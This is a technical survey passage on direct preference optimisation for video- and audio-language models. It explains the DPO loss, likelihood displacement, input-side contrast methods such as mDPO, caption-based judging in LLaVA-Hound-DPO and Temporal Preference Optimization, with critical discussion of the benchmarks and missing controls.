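# Direct preference optimisation for video-language and audio-language models

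## How direct preference optimisation works, and what video and sound change

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. Training widens the gap between the probabilities the model gives to the better and worse responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for text as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first train a separate model to score answers and then train the language model to earn high scores. Other researchers soon applied DPO to models that take single images as input, and then to video-language and audio-language models. Video-language models receive encoded video frames with a text prompt and answer in text. Audio-language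 models do the same with encoded sound, and in some systems also answer in speech.

In text, "better" often means more helpful or more polite, but for a response about a recording it mostly means truer to what happened. The worse response may put two events in the wrong order or describe something that is not in the video or sound (an error called hallucination). A model can also answer correctly without using the recording, because the text alone makes some answers more likely. After "the chef picks up the knife", for example, chopping is a safe guess. This tendency to answer from what the text makes likely is called the model's language prior. Much of the work on DPO for video and sound aims to make models rely more on the recording and less on this prior.

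### From a recording to tokens

A language model processes a sequence of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). To give it a video, a program picks some of the frames, say 32. An image encoder, a network already trained on images, divides each frame into a grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector. A small connecting network then maps these vectors into the space of the language model's word vectors, and the language model processes them along with the question. A grid of 24 by 24 patches gives 576 vectors per frame, or 18,432 for 32 frames, so many systems merge neighbouring patches to shorten the sequence.

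Sound is processed in a similar way. A program converts the waveform into a spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band over time. An audio encoder turns short slices of the spectrogram into vectors, and a connecting network passes them to the language model. At one vector per 40 milliseconds, a 30-second clip becomes 750 vectors.

The weak point for video is the first step, sampling frames. Thirty-two evenly spaced frames from an hour of footage are almost two minutes apart, so an event that lasts ten seconds has roughly a one-in-eleven chance of appearing in any of them. If it falls between frames, the evidence for the answer never reaches the language model, and no training loss can recover it. Worse, if an annotator who watched the whole video preferred a response that mentions the missed event, training on that pair rewards the model for asserting something its input does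 not show. Temporal grounding, which means basing an answer on the right moments of a recording or stating when those moments occur, therefore depends on sampling as well as preference training.

Audio encoders process a clip without gaps, but they encode overlapping sounds in the same vectors. Many also accept only a fixed-length window, so long recordings have to be split into segments.

Preference training also tends to leave the encoders unchanged. In *ACPO*, a study of image models, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) froze the vision encoder and the connecting network and updated only the language model. In a set-up like theirs, DPO can change how the language model uses the vectors it receives, but not the vectors themselves.

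### The loss

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF. A reward $r(x,y)$ scores a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, and training looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. This problem has an exact solution, in which the best model multiplies each starting probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales so that everything sums to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around and wrote the reward in terms of the model:

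$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the standard statistical model of pairwise choice, due to Bradley and Terry, makes the probability that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their rewards. Both responses share the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the DPO loss, in which $\rho$ stands for the logarithm of the two models' ratio in the formula above:

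$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid x)-\rho(y_l\mid x)]\big)$$

The symbols mean the following.

- $x$ is the input. For a video-language or audio-language model it comprises the recording and the text prompt together.
- $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one ("w" for winner, "l" for loser).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ the average over it.
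- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole response $y$. It is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.
- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model.
- $\rho(y\mid x)=\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ is the log-ratio of the response $y$.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective holds the model near the reference; 0.1 is a common value.
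- $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

The log-ratio is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. Multiplying the log-ratio by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward, and the margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected one's. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, and it pushes harder on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

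One practical advantage of DPO is that it needs two models in memory where classic RLHF needs four, according to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Two of the weaknesses listed in the survey matter for recordings. DPO does poorly on prompts unlike those in its training data, and it judges a response as a whole, so one wrong event in a long video caption counts against all the correct sentences around it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out another weakness, which is that DPO enforces the penalty for drift only at the ideal solution, not while the model is being trained towards it. This second survey also uses a single notation to describe DPO and the later methods IPO, KTO and SimPO, which change the shape of the loss, the kind of label or the use of a reference model.

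### Two pairs with the same loss

Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has worked as intended on a pair, raising the chosen response's log-ratio from 0 to +2 and lowering the rejected response's from 0 to −3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as under the reference model. The margin is $0.1\times(2-(-3))=0.5$, and the loss has fallen from $\log 2\approx0.69$ to $-\log\sigma(0.5)\approx0.47$.

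If the log-ratios are instead −4 for the chosen response and −9 for the rejected one, the margin is again $0.1\times(-4-(-9))=0.5$ and the loss is again 0.47, because the loss depends only on the gap between the log-ratios. But the chosen response is now about 55 times less likely than it was under the reference model.

The second case is likelihood displacement, a common problem in which the probability of the chosen response falls during DPO while the gap to the rejected one still widens. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven earlier papers as evidence that DPO tends to drive both responses' probabilities towards zero. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the chosen response's probability falls on held-out test data as well as on the training pairs.

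Probabilities over all possible responses sum to one, so any probability that the two responses in a pair lose goes to responses outside the pair. Whether this displacement does harm depends on which responses gain. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied this by training three text models of one to eight billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers. When "Yes" was chosen over "No", the probability of "Yes" in Llama-3-8B fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability moved to spellings such as "yes", which Razin and colleagues call benign. When "No" was chosen over "Never", the probability of "No" in OLMo-1B fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained. They call this catastrophic because the model moves closer to the opposite of what the pair was meant to teach. In a larger experiment, training Llama-3-8B-Instruct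 to prefer refusals on unsafe prompts also had the opposite effect, cutting its refusal rate on a standard test from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Their explanation turns on similarity. When the model's internal vectors for the chosen and the rejected response point in much the same direction, pushing the second down drags the first down too. They built a score from those vectors, and filtering out the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals, more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss did. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to reproduce given target answers, with no rejected answers.)

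The two responses in a preference pair for video or sound are often similar by design. To teach event order, for example, one might pair "she reads the letter, then sits down" with "she sits down, then reads the letter". The risk of displacement from such pairs has to be measured case by case, because Razin and colleagues found that overlap in wording predicts displacement poorly and that one has to look at the model's internal vectors. *LeanPO* (2025) argues that the similarity between neighbouring video frames makes displacement worse.

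For image models Huang and colleagues make the case that displacement feeds hallucination directly. The chosen and the rejected description of a picture usually share many correct words, such as the names of the objects really there. Pushing down the rejected description pushes those down as well, and the probability drifts to phrases that the language prior favours. Their remedy multiplies the rejected response's reward by a coefficient between 0 and 1, which shrinks once the margin passes a target that grows with the length of the two responses. In the example above, with log-ratios of −4 and −9 and a target of 0.2, the coefficient works out at two thirds, so the downward push on the rejected response weakens by a third. Huang and colleagues report that the reward of the chosen response then stops falling on InternVL models, which read images. The step from there to hallucination is less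 secure. They trained on about 320,000 pairs of their own that they have not made public, and a method that changes the push on the rejected side changes other things besides displacement. (A separate method for models that combine sound and picture also goes by the name ACPO.)

### Changing the response or changing the recording

A preference pair for a recording can contrast either two responses or two versions of the recording. A response-side contrast, used in the original DPO by Rafailov and colleagues, compares two responses to the same input. For example, "the dog barks before the door slams" is better than "the door slams before the dog barks" for a clip where the dog barks first. In an input-side contrast, the response stays the same and the recording changes, so the correct sentence about the dog should be likelier given the original clip than given the clip played backwards. The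 deliberate alteration that produces the worse input is called a perturbation, and usually involves dropping frames, reversing the clip or adding noise.

The case for input-side contrast is that response-side contrast allows a shortcut. If rejected responses tend to be longer, or vaguer, or to mention implausible objects, a model can lower the loss by learning to avoid that style, without using the recording. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested for this on images in *mDPO*. They trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small image-reading model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. On MMHalBench, a hallucination test on which GPT-4 grades free-form answers from 0 to 6, the model trained without images scored about the same as the one trained with them, or slightly higher. DPO with images had only raised Bunny's score from 2.11 to 2.28, and two runs that both change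 the model little will score similarly, but the images were not needed for whatever DPO did teach.

Their method, mDPO, adds two terms to the standard loss. Write $m$ for the image (or, later, the video or sound) and $q$ for the question, so that the pair $m,q$ takes the place of the input $x$ in the log-ratio $\rho$. The first term is ordinary DPO with the true image $m_w$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}_m}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\rho(y_l\mid m_w,q)]\big)$$

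The conditional term is the input-side contrast. It keeps the chosen response on both sides and swaps the true image for an altered one, $m_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CoPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\rho(y_w\mid m_l,q)]\big)$$

The anchored term deals with likelihood displacement. It penalises the model when the implicit reward of the chosen response falls below a value $\delta$, which Wang and colleagues set to 0:

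$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AncPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\delta\big)$$

The full loss is the unweighted sum of the three terms. The anchor distinguishes the two cases that DPO treats alike. It is about 0.60 when the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2, and about 0.91 when the log-ratio is −4. The anchor discourages displacement but does not rule it out, because a large enough reduction in the other two terms can outweigh the increase in the anchor.

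The conditional term is a sensible contrastive loss, but it does not follow from the model of human choice behind DPO. DPO's derivation requires $Z(x)$ to cancel, which it does because both responses answer the same input. In the conditional term the inputs differ, so the two $Z$ factors differ too, and the term leaves them out. A model can also satisfy the term by detecting the damage (a crop, a burst of noise) and making the response unlikely whenever damage is present, which teaches it little about the content of intact recordings. How one alters the input therefore matters a good deal.

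Wang and colleagues' 2024 results cover only still images. They used the same 10,000 pairs and settings for DPO and mDPO. In the table, higher is better for the MMHalBench score and for coverage, which is the share of the objects in the image that the description mentions. Lower is better in the other two columns.

| Wang and colleagues | MMHalBench score (0–6) | Object HalBench: responses with an invented object (%) | AMBER: object coverage (%) | AMBER: responses with a hallucination (%) |
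|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-v1.0-3B | 2.11 | 43.0 | 75.6 | 64.9 |
| with DPO | 2.28 | 44.3 | 74.1 | 58.9 |
| with mDPO | 2.96 | 27.0 | 67.4 | 37.7 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 2.19 | 54.7 | 51.8 | 34.7 |
| with DPO | 2.14 | 49.0 | 55.1 | 34.5 |
| with mDPO | 2.39 | 35.7 | 52.4 | 24.5 |

Hallucination drops sharply on both models. For Bunny, some of the drop comes with leaving out more of what is in the image. Its coverage falls by eight points, which Wang and colleagues call minor. LLaVA's coverage shows no such fall from its starting point. The gain on MMHalBench is also uneven. About half of Bunny's improvement over DPO comes from one of the eight question types, questions with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Correcting a false premise requires looking at the picture, so one would hope to see an improvement there, but one question type is weak support for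 a general claim.

Bunny scored 2.96 with both the conditional and anchored terms in the loss, 2.50 without the anchored term, and 2.36 without the conditional term, so most of the gain appears only when the two work together. The choice of altered image also mattered. With an unrelated random image as $m_l$, 40.7% of responses on Object HalBench contained an invented object, compared with 27.0% for the default, a random crop of 0–20% of the original. Wang and colleagues think a random image is too easy to reject. (Their wording leaves it unclear whether the crop keeps 0–20% of the image or removes it.) The three formulas are not specific to images, and *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization* (Cosgrove, Grace and Wang, 2026) applies them to sound, with distorted audio as the altered input.

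### Context blindness

A result from August 2026 suggests that the problem is not limited to DPO's original form. *Context Blindness in DPO* (Ko, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preference training teaches image models to use helpful context, in this case an accurate caption added to the prompt. Its measure, the contextual preference gain, is the margin between the grounded and the hallucinated response with the caption, minus the same margin without it. The image is present in both cases. If training had taught the model to rely on the caption, the gain would be clearly positive.

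One study trained Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B with DPO, with SimPO (which drops the reference model and averages the log-probability over the response's length) and with RDPO (which adds a correction for length). On 2,000 examples from the training data, it measured the gain, which is how much a richer context raises a model's preference for the grounded answer. The gains clustered near zero for all three methods. Across the models compared, those with a higher gain hallucinated less.

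Since every implicit reward is relative to the reference model, a gain of zero means that training left the model's use of the caption unchanged. The model may already have been using the caption well, and a model that gets little from the caption may be getting what it needs from the image. The finding is therefore narrower than "DPO models ignore their input", and it concerns captions, which video and audio models seldom have. The structure of the loss is still relevant to those models, because DPO compares two responses under one fixed input and so does not require a bigger margin when the input is more informative.

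Ko and colleagues then made that requirement explicit. Their version adds one term that rewards a positive gain and another that applies DPO to the prompt without the caption. Compared with DPO on the same data including captions, it reduced the share of Qwen's responses with an invented object from 2.5% to 1.6% on Object HalBench, and the hallucination rate from 17.5% to 16.1% on AMBER. Either term alone made most of the scores worse. A variant that removed the image and kept the caption did as well on Object HalBench, but its hallucination rate on AMBER was 18.2%, slightly worse than the DPO baseline. This is weak evidence that input-side contrast in general may teach a model less when the alteration destroys the main evidence than when it removes a supplement.

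Qwen2-VL-Instruct-2B had a hallucination rate of 16.1% on Object HalBench before any preference training, well below the 27.0% that Bunny reached after mDPO. Preference training had far more room to improve the models of early 2024.

### What to compare a DPO result with

Papers on DPO often compare the trained model with the same model before training. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on good answers from the effect of contrasting them with rejected ones. The good answers in preference data are frequently written by a stronger model or checked against the recording, and DPO raises their probability relative to the rejected ones. A model may improve because it was trained on good answers in the right format and on the right kind of material, in which case the rejected answers were unnecessary.

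The fair control for DPO is SFT on the chosen responses alone, with the same starting model, recordings, prompts and amount of training. Any gain DPO makes over that run comes from the preference comparison. For an input-side method, the control also leaves out the altered recordings. The no-image run of Wang and colleagues separately tests whether the recording played any part in training, and a careful study of video or sound would include both runs.

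Rafailov and colleagues ran the SFT control in their original paper under the name Preferred-FT. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the human-written reference about 61% of the time, while Preferred-FT did not significantly improve on the model it started from. The rejected answers clearly helped in that experiment. But the chosen summaries came from a model much like the one being trained, which therefore had little to gain from imitating them. In multimodal work, the chosen answers often come from a much stronger system. Huang and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-4o to write the chosen captions and the model being trained to write the rejected ones. They did not test SFT on the chosen captions, which might have produced much of the improvement by itself.

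Wang and colleagues did not run the SFT control either. Their comparison of mDPO with DPO is sound, since both use the same pairs, but the anchored term rewards a higher probability for the chosen response regardless of the rejected one's probability, much as SFT does. An SFT run would have shown how much of the improvement came from raising the chosen response's probability.

### Benchmarks that several experiments share

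Experiments on video-language models report many different tests, but five recur.

- Video-MME has 2,700 multiple-choice questions on 900 videos, from eleven seconds to an hour long, and reports short, medium and long videos separately.
- MLVU covers nine tasks on videos from about three minutes to two hours, including finding a single detail, counting actions and putting them in order.
- LongVideoBench asks multiple-choice questions about subtitled videos of up to an hour; each question points to a particular passage, which the model has to locate before it can answer.
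- VideoHallucer pairs a question about something in the video with one about something that is not there, and gives credit only if the model answers both correctly, so that always saying "yes" earns nothing.
- EventHallusion tests for invented events, with videos selected so that what usually happens in such a scene, or what the wording of the question suggests, points to the wrong answer.

The first three benchmarks measure general video understanding. A model can gain points on them from its language prior, because some answer options are implausible whatever the video shows, and guessing among four options gives 25% on average. A rise of a point or two on Video-MME is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the video more. VideoHallucer and EventHallusion test this more directly, but they cover a narrower range of what people ask about videos.

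## LLaVA-Hound-DPO: captions as a stand-in for the video

Applying DPO to video requires judging which of two answers about a video is better. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, used ChatGPT to score the answers. ChatGPT could not take video as input at the time, so it compared them with a detailed caption. They describe the resulting model, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, as the first successful use of DPO on a video-language model, and several later methods use it as a baseline.

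LLaVA-Hound-DPO is now far behind newer models. Kulkarni and Fazli (2025), in *VideoPASTA*, measured it at 34.2% on Video-MME, not far above chance, while Qwen2.5-VL, which is about the same size, scored 62.2%. Many developers have also moved on to judges that take video frames as input, or to reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, but captions are still used as evidence in altered forms.

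### From ten frames to 17,000 pairs

Zhang and colleagues collected 900,000 videos: 400,000 from WebVid and 450,000 from VIDAL, both general collections, and 50,000 from ActivityNet, which focuses on human activities. They gave ten evenly spaced frames from each video to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images but not video, and it wrote a detailed caption.

Every stage of training used these captions. Zhang and colleagues first trained an existing model, Video-LLaVA, to produce them, along with 650,000 captions of still images. For SFT, they had ChatGPT turn captions into questions with reference answers, then trained the model on 240,000 of these question-answer pairs and 600,000 instructions about images. The resulting model, LLaVA-Hound-SFT, was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

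1. The SFT model answered 20,000 of the questions six times each, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to differ.
2. For each of the 120,000 answers, ChatGPT received the caption, the question, the reference answer and the model's answer. It wrote a short explanation and gave a score from 1 to 5, considering relevance, accuracy, clarity and completeness.
3. An answer with a score of 3 or more could become the chosen response, and one below 3 the rejected response. Questions whose six answers all fell on the same side of the line dropped out.
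4. About 17,000 pairs remained, and Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on them for three passes with $\beta=0.1$.

In one of the paper's examples, someone draws a yen sign, the caption mentions it, and ChatGPT gives the answer "dollar sign" a score of 2. The paper's text describes picking the two answers at random, one from each side of the score cutoff, but a diagram in a peer-reviewed version (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) pairs the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. Anyone reproducing the work would have to check the code.

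Only the responses differ within a preference pair, and the model being trained generates both. A stronger system influences which response is preferred, but the model does not imitate that system's wording during DPO.

### How far the judge agrees with GPT-4V

Zhang and colleagues checked ChatGPT's scores against GPT-4V, which scored the same answers from the frames. They sampled 200 videos from each collection, with one question per video and two answers, only one of which ChatGPT had preferred. GPT-4V returned scores for both answers on 490 of the 600 videos.

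The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.47, which Zhang and colleagues call moderate. More than 75% of ChatGPT's scores were within 1.31 points of GPT-4V's, which for whole numbers means at most one point apart. When GPT-4V preferred one of the answers, it agreed with ChatGPT in 286 cases and disagreed in 107. That is 73% agreement, compared with 50% expected by chance. The other 97 of the 490 videos must have been ties, so GPT-4V agreed with ChatGPT's preference on 58% of all the videos. If GPT-4V was right, ChatGPT marked the wrong answer as better in more than a quarter of the untied pairs.

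GPT-4V also scored answers higher, averaging 3.5 against ChatGPT's 2.9. The threshold between chosen and rejected answers is 3, so changing the judge would have moved many answers across it.

GPT-4V's judgments may not have been right. GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so if it misread the frames the same way both times, the two judges would agree on a mistake. The judges also differed in more than the evidence they were given, because only ChatGPT's prompt included a reference answer. Human scores for a few hundred answers would have been a stronger test. Zhang and colleagues say only that the findings "cautiously support" this kind of evaluation.

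### Results before and after DPO

The usual tests for such models in early 2024 were MSVD-QA, MSRVTT-QA and TGIF-QA, three older sets of questions about short clips. ChatGPT judges whether the model's answer matches the reference. The last column of the table averages results on new questions about videos in the same three collections. Zhang and colleagues had ChatGPT write these questions from GPT-4V captions.

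| Accuracy (%), Zhang and colleagues | MSVD-QA | MSRVTT-QA | TGIF-QA | Average | Average on caption-based questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 71.8 | 59.0 | 48.4 | 59.70 | 34.4 |
| LLaVA-Hound-SFT | 75.7 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 62.65 | 63.6 |
| LLaVA-Hound-DPO | 80.7 | 70.2 | 61.4 | 70.75 | 72.0 |

DPO raised the average on the older sets from 62.65% to 70.75%. The 2025 version adds Next-QA, where accuracy rose from 60.6% to 74.3%.

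ChatGPT both labelled the training pairs and graded these tests, so a model could gain by learning to give the kind of answer ChatGPT rates highly. The overlap is greatest for the caption-based questions, where Zhang and colleagues deliberately used the same ChatGPT version and scoring method as for the training data. The SFT model beats Video-LLaVA by 29 points on these questions but by only 3 on the older ones, so the caption-based test seems to favour models trained on similar captions. DPO adds about 8 points on both kinds of question. This supports DPO, since other people compiled the older questions and answers, but ChatGPT's grading could still favour the DPO model on both.

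The caption-based results are another sign that DPO fitted the judge's threshold. An answer counts as correct if it scores 3 or more, the same threshold that divided the training pairs. On the TGIF videos, DPO raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points. Each answer that crosses the threshold gains at least one point, so this alone should have raised the average score by about 0.08. The average rose by only 0.05, from 3.07 to 3.12, so other answers must have lost points. The same happened on MSVD. On the remaining collections, the average score rose in line with accuracy, so fitting the threshold cannot explain the whole gain.

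Zhang and colleagues point out that the older sets have weaknesses too. Many questions are ungrammatical, and the reference answers are single words. For example, the reference answer to "what do a show about on a cartoon show?" is "superhero". The SFT model described a speech bubble with words that do not appear in the video, while the DPO model answered that the show seemed to be about adventure and exploration. Zhang and colleagues call the second answer more accurate. It is also vaguer, and a one-word reference is not enough to tell whether a model has become more accurate or more cautious.

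Scores depend heavily on which ChatGPT version is used for evaluation. The SFT model averages 62.65% on the older sets under one version and 74.83% under another, a bigger difference than the one DPO made. All three versions tested ranked the seven models in the same order, and DPO's gain stayed between 7 and 10 points, so comparisons within one version are reasonably safe, but comparisons between papers that don't name the version are not.

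The SFT control is missing here too. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone could have helped, even though the model wrote them itself, because its sampled answers varied widely in quality. The closest run to this control used ChatGPT's reference answers as the chosen responses and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. Its accuracy on the caption-based questions fell about 3 points below the SFT model's. So contrast with rejected answers did not help for every kind of pair, and scoring the model's own answers contributed something. But this run doesn't separate the effect of the chosen answers from that of the rejected ones.

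Zhang and colleagues also tested the DPO model as a ranker. The SFT model produced up to 64 candidate answers per question, and the DPO model picked the best. On their caption-based MSRVTT questions, a single sampled answer from the SFT model was correct 43.3% of the time, its most likely answer (without random sampling) 57.8%, and the best of 64 about 62%. The DPO model's own answers reached 68.29%. They conclude that DPO generalises better to writing answers than to ranking them. Another possibility is that DPO moved probability to answers that the SFT model seldom produces, in which case even 64 samples would rarely include them. Because ChatGPT also graded this experiment, the results can't show whether those answers are more accurate or only closer to the kind ChatGPT scores highly.

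### What the caption leaves out

ChatGPT could compare an answer with the caption but not with the video. If the caption is wrong, a correct answer gets a lower score, and DPO may train the model against it. Omissions do less direct harm, because the questions also came from the captions and so are rarely about what the captions leave out. But if an answer includes a detail that the caption doesn't mention, ChatGPT can't tell whether it is true.

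For the 2025 version, human annotators compared 75 captions with their videos and found false statements in 14 and missing items in 8. Two of the published examples concern change over time. In one, a truck drives away from the camera, but the caption describes it as approaching. In the other, the scoreboard at a field hockey match changes from 0–2 to 1–2, but the caption gives only the first score. Zhang and colleagues attribute the scoreboard error to the use of static frames. If a question had asked for the final score, the correct answer would have contradicted the caption and could easily have become the rejected response. The annotators may also have been lenient. The truck caption describes the engine getting louder, which GPT-4V could not have known from silent frames, but they did not mark this as an error.

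Ten frames preserve the rough order of scenes, but in a one-minute video they are six or seven seconds apart, so a caption writer often has to guess which way something moved or which of two quick actions came first. *VideoJudge* (Waheed, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that a judge model with video input gave better ratings as it received more frames, up to about 120.

A judge that sees frames does not always beat one that reads a caption. Waheed and colleagues compared text judges, which read descriptions written by Qwen2.5-VL-72B, with video judges, which saw the frames directly. They conclude in their abstract that video input is crucial, but their results are more mixed. One test measured how often a judge rated the correct answer to a LongVideoBench question above a wrong one. A text judge with 8 billion parameters scored 0.64, while a video judge with 7 billion scored 0.57. Video judges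 with 32 and 72 billion parameters scored 0.73 and 0.71, but the largest text judge had only 14 billion, so part of the video judges' lead may be due to size.

A caption can help even a judge that has the video. *VCap* (2026), a method for training captioning models, uses a reward model that receives both the video and a reference caption. Without the caption, the reward model missed many of the facts it marked when it had one. Using captions was therefore a smaller weakness of LLaVA-Hound-DPO than giving its judge no other evidence and basing the captions on so few frames.

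### The same pairs on newer models

Kulkarni and Fazli trained four newer video-language models on the LLaVA-Hound pairs and tested each on seven benchmarks. Of the 28 scores, 23 went down and 5 went up. Most losses were between one and three points, and the largest was 5.6. *VistaDPO* (2025) and the work on Temporal Preference Optimization also used the pairs as a baseline. *VistaDPO* reports better hallucination scores but lower accuracy on basic and descriptive questions.

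Kulkarni and Fazli were promoting a rival method, and their test puts the old data at a disadvantage. The answers in the pairs came from a weaker model of early 2024, so the newer models were learning to choose between answers they would seldom give. The benchmarks are also largely multiple-choice, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained for open-ended answers. The result shows that the 17,000 pairs are of little use to newer models. It is weaker evidence against the recipe, in which each model would generate fresh answers.

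One result counts against the argument about time. Although the old pairs relied on captions from ten frames, they raised Qwen2.5-VL from 35.0% to 42.2% on the temporal questions in Video-MME, while its scores on spatial, action and object questions fell by up to two points. Kulkarni and Fazli don't explain the gain, which concerns one model on one part of a benchmark.

### Cost, and later judges

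Zhang and colleagues justify using captions mainly by their lower cost. They put the cost of scoring at under $20, based on a price of $1.50 per million tokens, and cite an earlier project that paid $3,000 for 10,000 human judgements. GPT-4V cost $30 per million tokens. A video takes up about 2,048 tokens and a caption about 140, so giving GPT-4V the video would have cost nearly 300 times as much as using the caption, counting only the tokens for the video or caption itself.

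The $20 figure looks too low if ChatGPT scored each answer in a separate request, since sending a 140-token caption 120,000 times would alone cost $25. Even several times that sum would be cheap. The larger omission is the cost of the 900,000 GPT-4V captions. Waheed and colleagues argue that the price of a text judge should include the cost of writing the descriptions. Here the captions were also used for pre-training and SFT, and Zhang and colleagues released them for others to use, which spreads the cost.

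The LLaVA-Hound-DPO paper recommends using its caption-based benchmark only for development and tuning, followed by human evaluation, and describes the benchmark's results as indicative rather than definitive. The 2024 abstract presented the method as a way to detect hallucinations, but the 2025 abstract mentions only the quality of answers.

Open models can now do the job that GPT-4V was too expensive for. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Critic*, trained an open multimodal model to evaluate answers and supply rewards for preference training. *AVC-DPO* (2025) uses Qwen2.5-VL-72B to score video captions and keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than a set amount, a stricter filter than a single cutoff at 3. Text models are still used as judges. In *video-SALMONN 2* (2025), a text model compares each caption with a list of individual events from a reference caption, so it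 checks specific claims rather than judging the caption as a whole. *NEST* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to grade answers against ground-truth annotations.

Some developers no longer need a preference judge. According to the survey *Video-LMM Post-Training* (2025), group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) has become popular for video reasoning. In GRPO, a model answers the same question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. A program can do the scoring when the question has a known answer, such as a multiple-choice option or a timestamp. A free description of a video has no single correct answer, so developers training models to write such descriptions still rely on preference pairs and on judges like the one Zhang and colleagues introduced.

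## Temporal Preference Optimization: answers from the right and the wrong frames

Temporal Preference Optimization (TPO) makes preference pairs by changing which part of a video the model receives. The model answers a question once from footage that contains the answer and once from footage that lacks some or all of it, and DPO trains it to prefer the first answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Long-Form Video Understanding*, designed the method for long videos, where the relevant passage may be a small part. They object to LLaVA-Hound-DPO because its judge rated answers from text alone, whereas TPO ranks its answers mainly by the footage each was based on.

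### How TPO makes a pair

For their main experiment, Li and colleagues searched the internet with 200 keywords, collected 8,000 videos and made 10,000 pairs from them. Some of these pairs, which they call localised, concern a single passage:

1. A program picks a segment of the video and samples a few frames from it. CogVLM2, a model that reads images, writes a caption for each frame.
2. GPT-4o-mini receives the captions and writes a question about the segment.
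3. The model in training answers the question from the segment alone. This is the chosen response.
4. The same model answers again from the rest of the video, with the segment cut out. This is the rejected response.

The other pairs, called comprehensive, use questions about the whole video. The captions and the chosen response come from the same frames, at most 32 from across the video. The model generates the rejected response from a version of the video with some segments missing.

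GPT-4o-mini then receives the captions, the question and both answers, and discards a pair if the chosen answer is wrong or the rejected one is at least as good. Like LLaVA-Hound's judge, this filter can't check details that the captions omit, but its mistakes matter less because it doesn't decide which answer is the chosen one. The revised version of the paper reports no run without the filter, so the filter's contribution is unknown.

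In one published preference pair, the question is which quotation appears below a mural in the video and who said it. Given the segment with the mural, the model quotes a passage about joining a revolution and attributes it to John Lewis. Given the rest of the video, it answers "Forward, Warrior!" and attributes the phrase to a woman. The phrase appears in a different frame of the video. This makes the answer a good negative, because the model can't rule it out as implausible and has to connect the question to the right moment.

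A model could also lower its loss on this pair by learning to give longer answers, since the chosen answer is 60 words long and the rejected one is 15. In another published pair, about an exercise video, the chosen answer is also much longer. These examples are too few to show how common the difference is, and longer answers would not help on the multiple-choice tests that Li and colleagues used. In a third pair, about a pyramid diagram of wine grades, the chosen answer describes each level as a subset of the one above. That would make the lowest grade part of the highest, so the filter missed at least one error.

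TPO uses the altered video only to generate the rejected answer. During training, the model receives the same video with both answers, so TPO is a response-side contrast and DPO's derivation still holds. In mDPO's conditional term, by comparison, the altered input is part of the loss. A TPO pair can still do harm if the frames sampled for training miss the mural.

### The loss

TPO adds an SFT term on the chosen response to the DPO loss:

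$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$$

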